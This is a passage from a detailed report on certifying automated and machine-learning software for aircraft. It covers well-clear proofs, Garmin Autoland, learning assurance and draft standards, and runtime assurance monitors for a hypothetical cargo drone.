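τ = (*r*² − 4,000²) ÷ (*r* × *c*)

where *c* is the speed at which the horizontal distance is shrinking, in feet per second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at the same height, closing at 300 feet per second, stop being well clear when they are still about 11,850 feet apart. If they fly side by side at the same speed, the distance isn't shrinking, and they remain well clear until they are 4,000 feet apart.

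The NASA team wrote the algorithms in the notation of PVS, the proof-checking program that Costello and Xu used for their landing protocol. One algorithm checks headings in one-degree steps to find those the aircraft should avoid. The team proved that, within the model, this algorithm marks a heading as a conflict if and only if turning to it would lead to a loss of well clear within the prediction period.

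Proof also helped the NASA team choose the definition itself. The team proposed properties that any sensible definition should have. For example, both aircraft in an encounter should reach the same verdict, and two aircraft flying straight should lose well clear during at most one unbroken period. These properties helped to eliminate two of three candidate definitions. Dutle (2024), one of the developers, explains that, in practice, the second property means an alert will not disappear and then come back. *Formal Analysis of Extended Well-Clear Boundaries for Unmanned Aircraft* (2016) explained and corrected unexpected behaviour in the alerts, and the US standards body adopted the resulting recommendation. Proof can therefore find inconsistencies and odd consequences in requirements, as well as faults in code, but it can't show that 4,000 feet is far enough.

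The proofs apply to a mathematical model, not to the code, so Muñoz and colleagues tested whether the Java and C++ programs agreed with the model. They ran all three on 95 difficult encounters, with an average of 180 time steps in each. They compared the headings, speeds and climb rates at 400 random points in each range and counted a time step as a mismatch if more than 1% of the points disagreed. Fewer than one step in a thousand failed. This is a good result, but unlike a proof, it doesn't rule out errors in cases that weren't tested.

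Rounding is one possible source of disagreement. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited digits, so software could place an aircraft almost exactly 4,000 feet away on the wrong side of the limit. In *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues used a tool to generate C code for the well-clear definitions, with a proven bound on the rounding error. The code issues a warning whenever rounding might make it take a different branch from the exact calculation. Some of those warnings are false because the tool overestimates the error to be safe.

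The theorems also assume that the other aircraft flies straight. A light aircraft in an ordinary turn of 3 degrees per second changes its heading by 90 degrees in half a minute. DAIDALUS updates its prediction whenever new data arrive, so it will detect the turn, but the drone then has less time to respond than first predicted.

The first version also treated the reported positions as correct. In *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle added two ways to allow for sensor error. In one, the user sets a maximum error for each position and velocity. The theorem then guarantees that the software reports every real loss of well clear if the errors stay within those limits and the aircraft fly straight. If the user sets the limit for height at two standard deviations and the errors follow a normal distribution, the error will exceed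 the limit in about one reading in twenty, and the guarantee won't apply to those readings.

The other method limits the probability of a missed violation without assuming a shape for the error distribution, which makes it very cautious. Keeping the chance of an error beyond the limit in one direction below 1% requires a margin of nearly ten standard deviations, compared with about 2.3 for a normal distribution. The developers translated both methods into code by hand and postponed comparing the code with the model.

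No theorem covers a remote pilot who ignores the guidance or an aircraft the sensors never detect, such as a glider without a transponder. For the cargo drone, these may well be more likely causes of a collision than an error in the geometry.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland makes more decisions than the boundary function, and regulators have approved it for aircraft that carry passengers. If the pilot collapses, Autoland chooses an airport, flies there and lands. A passenger can start it with a button. According to a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, it also starts automatically if the cabin loses pressure, the aircraft has needed automatic levelling for some time, or the pilot has been inactive for too long.

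It then looks for a suitable airport and plans a route that accounts for terrain and bad weather. Distance and runway length also affect the choice of airport, as they did in its first real emergency. In flight, it broadcasts its intentions by radio, and screens show the passengers where and when they will land. aerokurier's *Mehr als 2500 Flugzeuge haben Garmin Autoland an Bord* adds that the system shuts down the engine after landing.

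This resembles the judgement that was so hard to specify for the UH-1, but Garmin has removed most of the difficulty by limiting the choices. According to Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, Autoland uses airports that have a satellite-based approach with both vertical and lateral guidance. There are thousands of these approaches, and they don't need the expensive radio equipment that airliners use to land in fog. At each airport, people have already surveyed the runway and designed a path to it that avoids obstacles. Autoland only has to compare known runways using data such as length, distance and weather, rather than look for a field.

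Autoland also leaves part of a pilot's work to other people. A pilot would look for a truck on the runway and negotiate with controllers, while Autoland announces what it is about to do and relies on controllers and other pilots to clear the way. The UK regulator therefore wrote its notice for air traffic staff and other airspace users.

The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in May 2020, as part of the Piper M600/SLS. Each model needs its own approval because aircraft differ in how they handle, slow down and stop. AVweb's *Garmin’s Autoland*, a commentary written before the approval, calls the software "high-level" and notes that the FAA could have rejected the whole idea of a system that lands the aeroplane.

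The Air Current reports that the safety case behind Autoland's certification assumed an incapacitated crew. This helps the applicant a great deal, because if Autoland fails after the only pilot has collapsed, the passengers are probably no worse off than they would have been without it. The more serious new danger is that Autoland might take over when the pilot is well, but the pilot can then switch it off. An uncrewed aircraft's landing function must work on every flight, and nobody aboard can override it. Autoland's approval therefore shows that existing methods can certify a function that chooses where to land, but the same evidence might not be enough for a drone that uses such a function every day.

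By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. Nearly 250 of them received it as a retrofit. It is available on more than 15 models:

| When | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| First approvals | Piper M600, Cirrus SF50 Vision Jet, Daher TBM 940 |
| 2025 | Cirrus's latest piston aircraft, the first piston models to have it |
| 2026 | HondaJet Elite II, Embraer Phenom 300EV, Pilatus PC-12 PRO, Epic E1000 AX |
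| Expected in 2027 | Cessna Citation M2, CJ3 and CJ4 (all Gen3), Beechcraft Denali |

The table leaves out some models, including older Beechcraft King Airs retrofitted with Autoland. One of these was the first aircraft to use Autoland in an emergency. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes a Garmin statement confirming that the system activated on 20 December 2025 and that the aircraft landed successfully at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft dates from 1984 and had received Autoland ten months before the landing.

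The two pilots were not incapacitated. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and that Autoland started by itself, which caused some initial confusion. The crew put on their oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland on. No passengers were aboard. The operator's chief executive said the pilots were ready to take back control, according to *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини.

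The landing shows that the whole sequence can work in an old aircraft outside a test programme, but it is very weak evidence of reliability. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) lists it as the only recorded real-world activation as of mid-October 2026, and one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to come mainly from its development and testing.

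The event also differed from the one assumed in the safety case, because the pilots were conscious. This probably made the flight safer, since they could step in. But if crews start using Autoland for help when they are busy, it will fly more often and in situations that its designers did not analyse. A complete set of DO-178C records would not show this change in use.

### A cargo aircraft without machine learning

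Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is applying the conventional approach to a whole flight. Its system is designed to taxi, take off, fly and land a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, while a remote pilot supervises. "We don't use AI on the airplane," chief executive Robert Rose told the NBAA, the US business aviation association. He said the company uses algorithms that will meet the FAA's safety standards and existing regulations. According to the NBAA's article, developers can still use machine learning on the ground to inform the design of algorithms, which they then verify in the usual way.

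The FAA has formally approved Reliable Robotics' certification plan, which Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA* describes as a broad road map covering the rules the system must satisfy, the means of compliance and the documents the company will deliver. In April 2026, the company said that the FAA had accepted its means of compliance, that it was now delivering the evidence, and that it would begin autonomous cargo operations that year. These operations are part of government programmes and don't require the finished certificate. In October, the company demonstrated a remotely piloted Caravan at Albuquerque's airport under one of these programmes, though AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* notes that the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard.

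In October 2026, Rose expected certification in 18 to 24 months for a version that keeps a pilot in the cockpit, according to UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million, surpasses $1 billion valuation*. Rose estimated that moving the pilot to the ground could take at least three years. The company flew a Caravan with nobody aboard in 2023, so even its first certificate would arrive about five years after that flight. A company that uses conventional software doesn't have to invent a new kind of evidence, but producing the familiar kind for a whole aircraft still takes years. The "near term" in the 2023 proposal looks realistic for single functions such as boundary-keeping, but optimistic for aircraft with no pilot aboard.

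### Why learned software does not fit

Existing software standards can certify only part of the cargo drone's path planner. A program that searches a map for a clear path is ordinary software, and developers could prove that every path it returns keeps a set distance from every obstacle on the map. But that proof would not cover a thin wire missing from the map, and whether the lidar detects a wire depends on the wire, the weather and the angle of the laser. The landing-site function is harder still to certify, because it probably has to learn what ponds, shrubs and people look like.

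Committees at SAE International and EUROCAE jointly reviewed the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems to see whether each was compatible with machine learning. They published the result in 2021 as a "statement of concerns", which SAE calls AIR6988 and EUROCAE calls ER-022. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems* (2021) describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the statement concludes that those standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

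The landing-site function can't complete the same steps as the motor cut-off. Its requirement might be to accept a site containing a person no more than once in 2,000 attempts. Developers can't break this down into low-level requirements for a programmer, because nobody can write out which patterns of pixels make up a person. Without low-level requirements, they can't trace the code to the requirements, as Durand and colleagues explained.

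Structural coverage is also uninformative for a neural network, the usual kind of learned image recogniser, because the network repeats the same few lines of multiplication and addition for every image. A single photograph of an empty field can run all of those lines, so developers could reach full statement coverage without testing the function on any image of a person.

A passed test is weaker evidence for a neural network than for the motor cut-off. The cut-off changes its behaviour only at the line and at the fifth reading, so a few tests on either side of those limits can represent all other flights. A network that recognises a person in a red coat may miss the same person in a green one, and developers don't know in advance where its behaviour changes.

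DO-178C allows developers to keep settings in a separate data file if they show that the file is correct and complete. This works for the coordinates of the drone's boundary, because a surveyor can check each one. It could also work for ACAS X, the FAA-developed collision-avoidance logic on which Reliable Robotics builds its detect-and-avoid system. An optimisation program fills in the ACAS X tables before flight, but each entry is the estimated penalty for one action in one situation, and engineers can recalculate it. The approach does not work for the learned values in a neural network, because a single value has no such meaning and there is nothing to check it against. Developers can examine the training data and the behaviour of the trained network as a whole, but DO-178C has no objectives for training data. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021)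 therefore also outlines what a new standard would need to accommodate learned components.

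## Learning assurance: evidence about data, training and the trained model

The cargo drone's landing-site function will probably depend on a neural network, so its developers will have no chain of requirements to show a certification official. *Learning assurance* is the proposed substitute. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) defines it as planned, systematic actions that justify confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished function must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also *generalise*, which means performing well on data not used in its training, and be *robust*, which means continuing to work despite blur, glare and similar disturbances.

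### What training does to traceability

A neural network is a very long chain of simple sums. In the commonest design, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results to a constant *b*, and passes on the total if it is positive:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The first inputs are the brightness values in a camera image. The last outputs are scores, perhaps one each for "person", "water" and "clear ground".

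No engineer chooses the weights. In *supervised* learning, people label a set of images with the right answers, and a cost function measures how far the network's outputs lie from those labels. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost:

new *w* = old *w* − step size × (change in cost per unit change in *w*)

If the network makes a large error on a photograph of a person in a green coat, the correction changes weights throughout the network, including weights that help it identify bushes. The next batch of photographs shows hay bales, and the weights change again. By the end of training, thousands of images have influenced each weight, so nobody can match a particular weight to a requirement.

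The data now provide the detail that used to come from requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) treats its data sets as high-level software requirements because the images directly determine what the system does. A missing kind of image is then as serious as a missing requirement, and harder to notice.

### From the operational domain to the flight computer

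Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA draws its learning assurance process as a W. The first V goes from requirements down to data and back up to a trained and verified model. The second V converts that model into a form the flight computer can run and tests the result.

| Step | What the developers do | Example for the landing-site function |
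|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | State the conditions in which the function must work | Daylight, short grass, 30 to 60 metres above the ground |
| Data requirements | State what the images must contain, and how many of each kind | People standing, sitting and lying down, in every season |
| Data sets | Collect and label the images, and keep training and test images apart | Images from 40 farms, with 10 farms reserved for the final test |
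| Training | Record the network design, the settings and the version of the data | A second engineer can repeat the training run |
| Model verification | Measure errors on unseen images and under disturbance | Missed people at each light level, with and without blur |
| Implementation | Convert the network into code for the aircraft's hardware | Less precise numbers, to save memory |
| Check of the deployed model | Compare it with the trained model on the same images | Same verdict on every test image, or an explanation |

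EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from a more detailed domain for its learned part. "Light rain" may be precise enough for a drone's flight manual, but the network's developers need to know how light rain affects an image, such as how many drops sit on the lens and how much contrast is lost. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), with authors at the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers have had no further guidance on how to define these domains and proposes a table format for doing so.

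The runway-sign study shows how quickly the data requirements grow. It called for images from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, from three ranges of distance, three of camera height and three of sideways offset. Those choices combine in 1,296 ways. The study's published traceability table covers 552 images, so at least 744 combinations have no image at all, and only 48 of the images show snow. The table still earns its keep, because it makes such gaps visible. (Its four weather counts add up to only 480, which suggests that 72 images have no weather tag.)

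A random split does not always keep test images independent of training images. A drone that films a field at 30 frames a second produces neighbouring frames that are almost identical. If one goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the test mostly measures how well the model has memorised its training images. Splitting the images by farm, so that all frames from one farm go into the same set, avoids this.

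Labelling errors limit what a test can establish. The example requirement for the drone allowed it to accept a site containing a person, water or a large object once in 2,000 attempts. If the people who label the test images overlook someone in one image out of 500, a network that makes the same mistake is scored as correct, and the test is weak evidence that the network meets the requirement. The people labellers are most likely to miss, such as somebody lying in long grass, are also the ones the network is most likely to miss.

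A network that is too simple makes mistakes even on its training images, but one that is too flexible can memorise them, so developers watch for both faults during training. A network that has memorised its training images might miss one person in 5,000 on the farms it trained on and one in 300 on new farms. EASA wants *generalisation bounds*, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on unseen data. These bounds normally assume that the unseen data come from the same mix of conditions as the sample, so a bound calculated from summer pictures doesn't apply to winter ones.

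The last step deals with faults introduced after training, when the network is converted to the version that flies. Suppose the drone rejects a landing site when the score for "person" reaches 0.500. The trained network gives an image 0.502, but the flight version, which stores its weights less precisely, gives it 0.497, and the drone lands. *Back-to-back testing*, in which both versions process the same images, can catch this, but only for the images tested.

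EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who need them. Engineers and accident investigators want a detailed account of how the model produced a result, while a pilot wants a short one in time to act on it. Recorded data matter more when there is no pilot aboard. If the drone crashes, an investigator will want the image, the scores and the software version.

### ARP6983/ED-324, the missing standard

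SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard that would turn these steps into objectives. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The 2022 article *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* describes the development process that was to form the core of the standard, and uses its earlier name, AS6983.

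SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented to the FAA in August 2025, describes the committee's seventh draft. The draft's central concept is the *machine learning constituent*, one or more models and the data processing they need to run, treated as a single unit for assurance. On the cargo drone, the constituent would contain the network, the software that crops and scales the camera image, and the software that turns scores into a list of candidate sites. Everything outside the constituent stays under the existing standards.

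The first issue has three limits:

- It covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. A drone that went on learning from its own landings would fall outside it.
- Developers may not use it if the hazard assessment calls for anything above Level C, or the equivalent level for ground systems.
- It leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately.

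The slides state that a deployed model is software, and is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error. These statements are consistent only if the requirement itself includes an error rate. A landing-site function that accepts one bad site in 3,000 is then "correct" against a limit of one in 2,000, even if one of its errors causes the aircraft to land on someone. Conventional software standards do not treat a program that is sometimes wrong as correct, and this may be the draft's largest departure from them.

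The committee has not yet issued the document. Its first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee planned to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish in June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The same page gives a target of June 2027 for reports on worked examples and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. After publication, regulators would still have to recognise the standard before applicants could rely on it.

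### Case studies at Levels D and C

Without a finished standard for machine learning, researchers have tried to apply existing ones. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) analyse a Level D system on paper. They assign training to the aircraft's systems engineers, who give the trained network to the software team to treat as its low-level requirements. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, so this approach avoids the traceability problem.

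The paper argues that under that arrangement a developer could meet every applicable objective for software, hardware and systems, assuming the network doesn't change in service and the developer uses ordinary methods for everything around it. The argument seems sound on a literal reading of the objectives, but it works because Level D requires so little, and it doesn't make the network any less opaque.

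Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, present a Level D example in which a model recognises military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. The model met the requirements on the usual accuracy measures, but its performance fell when the team added noise. Some images had no record of weather or lighting, and operators found the system's decisions hard to interpret in fast-changing scenes. Monitoring also revealed vehicles and conditions that were not represented in the training data.

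The team combines its checks into one score out of 100, a weighted average over four processes. An average can hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, scores of 100, 100, 100 and 40 average 85, which counts as "Strong Assurance" under the scheme.

The Runway Sign Classifier is the more ambitious experiment because it aims at Level C. It finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. Dmitriev and colleagues describe three uses for it. Showing the sign to a pilot needs Level D, warning the crew or braking automatically before the aircraft crosses a holding position needs Level C, and fully autonomous taxiing would need Level B or A.

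For Level C, the team built two networks that differ in as many ways as possible:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions first and then classifies them |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Developers | One person or group | A different person or group |

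A monitor passes on the first network's answer only if the second one reports the same type of sign in nearly the same place. It judges "nearly" by the overlap between the boxes that the networks draw around the sign:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

The average overlap on the test images was 0.66, and the team set the minimum at 0.32 so that the system would give an output more than 95% of the time. That is a loose test. Two boxes of the same size, one shifted sideways by half its width, overlap by 0.33 and still pass. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54 for the overlap, which is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that average. The fitted curve implies about 0.15.)

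The second network reached an average precision of 100% on its test images. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, so it doesn't count the signs the network missed. All the images came from simulators, and the study did not include the real camera or its processing.

The team then examined 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D. It met 14 directly and another four by testing the model instead of the code on a flight computer. For the remaining five, it argued that the two networks and the monitor make up for the missing evidence. Those five include structural coverage and the traceability of low-level requirements, the objectives that make neural networks hard to certify.

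The Level C claim therefore depends on the two networks making different mistakes. Suppose each misreads one sign in 100. If their errors are independent, both misread the same sign about once in 10,000. If a tenth of the errors have a common cause, such as fog, both misread the same sign about once in 1,000. Using different languages and different programmers does not prevent errors caused by fog. Both simulators also modelled the same three airports, and the study measured how well the boxes agreed, not how often both networks were wrong together.

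The design also has a regulatory problem. It treats each network as a Level D component and claims Level C for the pair, but EASA's concept paper, published the following year, says that developers should not reduce the assurance level of items inside a machine learning constituent. If EASA counted the two networks and the monitor as one constituent, the team would have to develop each network to Level C, and the five objectives would again be unresolved. The team's comparison also identified DO-178C objectives, such as checking that the test procedures are correct, that had no counterpart in EASA's guidance at the time.

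The FAA tried out the W-shaped process with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing a camera system that guides light aircraft to a runway. Dmitriev and colleagues describe the FAA's 2022 research report as a practical assessment of the process on that system. Daedalean had described the process in its own earlier publications, so the assessment shows that the process's inventors could apply it to a real design task. A company that had to learn the process from a document might do worse. The result also applies to other runways only if they resemble those in the data.

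### Formal verification and the ACAS Xu networks

All of these studies rely on testing, but mathematical proof is also possible for some networks. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance logic for uncrewed aircraft. Its tables take up about two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified flight hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate them in a few megabytes. Each network takes the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

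In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to test Reluplex, a program that proves properties of neural networks or finds counterexamples. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and a solver can check whether any input breaks the property. Each network has 300 units, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations of states, far too many to try. Reluplex therefore leaves units undecided and considers the two states separately only when it has to.

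Reluplex proved for 42 of the 45 networks that, for every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching. It found a counterexample to a second property, that when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network advises either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Successful tests could not have ruled out such a counterexample. Reluplex reached no result within its time limit on a third property, that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

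A few such properties are not a full specification. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a stronger check, using a hybrid design that keeps parts of the original tables. They divide the possible encounters into small boxes and, before any flight, use formal verification to find the boxes in which the network can only give advice consistent with the table. In flight, the aircraft uses the network in those boxes and the stored table entries in the rest. The design saves more memory when more boxes pass verification. Its safety argument depends on the tables, which engineers can inspect.

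The cargo drone's landing-site function lacks what both methods need. "Directly ahead and approaching" can be defined exactly with five numbers, but nobody can write an exact definition of "contains a person" in terms of perhaps a million pixels, which is why the developers need a network. There is also no trusted table of landing sites to fall back on. Proof can still help with narrower claims, for example that no small change in brightness alters the verdict on a given image. But it is strongest where the learned function replaces a calculation that somebody already understood, which the landing-site function does not do.

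### Where the regulators stand

EASA assigns each AI application an "AI level" based on who makes the decision. These levels are separate from assurance levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause.

| AI level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information in the background, with no link to a decision |
| 1A and 1B | The system helps a person to perceive (1A) or to choose (1B), and the person decides and acts |
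| 2A and 2B | The system can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person safeguards it from a distance |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision |

A drone that picks a landing site while its remote pilot watches is probably at Level 3A, or Level 2 if the pilot can actually follow and override each choice. If the radio link has failed, the drone is at Level 3B. EASA's second concept paper covers only Levels 1 and 2.

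Applicants have already had to comply with an EASA concept paper, although concept papers aren't law. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), EASA reported that it had received proposals to put neural networks into products under certification. It responded with a *special condition*, an extra requirement for features that existing rules don't cover. The condition cites the rules for small aeroplanes and requires the applicant to meet each applicable objective in the first concept paper, which dealt with Level 1. EASA has since confirmed that it is applying its concept papers to certification projects in this way. Learned functions that assist a pilot therefore already have a narrow route to certification, project by project.

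The general rules are less advanced. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act, with detailed specifications on trustworthiness that should let other parts of aviation adopt AI later. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the framework to particular fields such as aircraft design.

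EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June, for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3, along with reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge), and discusses operations in which the human is remote or absent. It is the first EASA guidance on learned functions to address the cargo drone's situation, but it is two steps away from being a rule.

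At a conference in September, EASA (2026) gave other regulators a list of questions to ask in the meantime. Several concern what happens after approval, such as how an operator would notice that performance had declined or that conditions had drifted from the training data. A new crop in the fields below the aircraft could cause such a drift even if the software had not changed.

The FAA has published a plan but no comparable set of objectives. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes *learned* AI, which developers freeze before use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours starting with lower-risk uses, working within existing safety rules and relying on industry standards. The August 2025 meeting where the ARP6983 committee presented its draft was one of the FAA's follow-up steps. Because the plan depends so heavily on industry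 standards, each delay to ARP6983 probably delays the US route to certification as well.

### Is Level C the right ceiling?

EASA's concept paper and the draft standard set the same limit on learned components. EASA says that it will at first accept none at Level A or B, and will allow unsupervised learning, which works without labels, only at Level D. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience with its guidance and not yet an agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the higher levels. EASA expects to revisit the limit as experience accumulates.

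The case studies support this. The most careful public attempt at Level C needed alternative arguments for five objectives, used simulated images, and relied on an untested assumption about shared errors. On the severity scale for large aeroplanes, Level B corresponds to failures that may happen no more than once in ten million flight hours. Nobody has shown how to connect a data set of a few hundred images, or even a few million, to that rate. The committee also sees the ceiling as protection against surprises from a new technology, which is reasonable because a single mistake in the data would be present in every aircraft that carries the model.

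The objection is that the ceiling is just below the level required by the functions that autonomy needs most. For example, a system may read runway signs to assist a pilot but not to replace one. The same limit affects the cargo drone, because a bad landing in a suburban garden could kill someone. On the large-aeroplane scale that is a hazardous failure, which calls for Level B. Developers also have no good alternative to learning for these functions. EASA remarks that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods, which may suit route planning but are not much use for recognising a child in tall grass.

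Designers can sometimes stay under the ceiling by giving the learned part less to do. The Xwing runway detector needed only Level C because conventional software limited what it could pass to the controls, and the hybrid ACAS Xu design uses the same approach. The drone's makers could use lidar and ordinary geometry to reject slopes and solid obstacles, and use the network only to detect people and water. That would reduce the network's role, but lidar may not distinguish a person lying flat in a field from level ground, and detecting that person would then depend entirely on the network. Restricting the drone to empty farmland would help more, because mistakes there would be less severe. For now, therefore, the ceiling supports the 2023 proposal's advice to choose the concept of operations carefully and rules out the suburban flight.

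Proposed Issue 3 may loosen this slightly. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) reports that it would let applicants lower the assurance level by one for a function with a demonstrated "net safety benefit", though never for the most catastrophic failures. If EASA adopts this, a Level B landing-site function could be assured to Level C instead. The applicant would have to show that drones with the function hurt fewer people than drones without it. That is easier to believe for an emergency landing, where the alternative is an uncontrolled crash, than for a routine delivery.

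The promise to revisit the ceiling is weakened because experience with systems that advise pilots is poor evidence about systems that act alone. The pilots will have quietly corrected many of the errors. According to mefby, the new draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service and its developers collect the results. The cargo drone could make practice choices over the suburb while still landing on its surveyed pad. Those choices would count as shadow operations, and no pilot would be correcting the errors.

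## Runtime assurance: a trusted monitor and a trusted backup

Because of the Level C ceiling, the cargo drone's makers can build some functions that they can't assure to the required level. Runtime assurance is a way to fly such a function anyway, with a trusted monitor to detect its errors and a trusted backup to take over.

For example, the drone's path planner may use any method, including machine learning, to choose a route between masts and trees. A separate monitor measures the distance to whatever lies ahead and stops the drone if the planner takes it too close. The makers then have to show that the drone can always stop in time, which is much easier than showing that the planner never makes a mistake.

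### The five parts

Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, give NASA's preliminary recommendations for this arrangement. They place four protective parts around the complex function:

| Part | What it does | On the cargo drone |
|---|---|---|
| Input assurance | Checks sensor data and sends the right data to the monitor and the backup | Compares the satellite position with the motion sensors |
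| Complex function | Does the job, with less assurance than the other parts | Plans a path around obstacles |
| Monitor | Looks for signs that the flight is about to become unsafe | Compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance needed to stop |
| Switching logic | Disconnects the complex function and connects the backup | Sends the backup's commands to the motors |
| Backup function | Keeps the aircraft safe, although it may not finish the job | Brakes and hovers |

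The monitor can watch the complex function's inputs, its outputs or its internal workings. If it checks only the inputs, it can detect that the light is too poor for the camera, but not that the planned path runs through a mast. If it checks only the outputs, it needs a definition of a safe path, which depends on where the obstacles are. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) adds that the monitor and the complex function may get out of sync. At 20 metres per second, for example, a path based on a half-second-old image starts ten metres behind the drone.

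The switching logic also needs a rule for handing control back. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish two kinds of system. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the danger has passed. If the planner's path still runs through the mast, the drone will stop, start towards the mast and stop again. This rapid switching, called *chatter*, can wear out motors and interrupt other equipment. A *latched* system keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the planner producing a new path that clears the mast.

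### ASTM F3269 and the NASA principles

The industry standard for runtime assurance is F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. ASTM approved the current edition in July 2021 to replace one from 2017. The standard presents runtime assurance as an alternative to *design-time assurance*, its name for the usual safety assessment and development process. ASTM intends it for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. Under F3269, a drone maker could therefore buy a commercial autopilot that has none of the records DO-178C requires and build the protective parts around it.

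According to Brat and Pai, F3269 requires the system safety analysis to set the level of assurance for those parts. Exactly one function may control the output at any time, and the backup's output must be available the moment the backup is selected. The design must also handle jolts and delays during the switch.

Brat and Pai base their own recommendations on four principles:

- The protective parts must themselves be highly trusted.
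- Their assurance must match the worst harm that they are there to prevent.
- Their assurance may not be lower than that of the function they watch.
- Using them does not remove the duty to assure the watched function.

Brat and Pai differ most from F3269 on the last principle. They argue that an applicant must show that the whole integrated system is safe, and that assuring the complex function adds another layer of defence against unforeseen interactions. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because under F3269, designers should not use runtime assurance "as a substitute for poor complex function design and/or implementation". Brat and Pai point out that judging whether a design is poor requires assurance objectives.

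Hobbs and colleagues put more weight on the work the arrangement saves. They call it a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers, partly because engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification each time they change the complex function. A company could update its path planner every month without changing the certified monitor. They too say that engineers still need some confidence in the complex function, but the saving they describe is largest when the required level of confidence is low.

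### When the monitor has to step in

Suppose the drone is flying straight towards a mast at speed *v* and can slow down by *a* metres per second every second. Stopping takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*).

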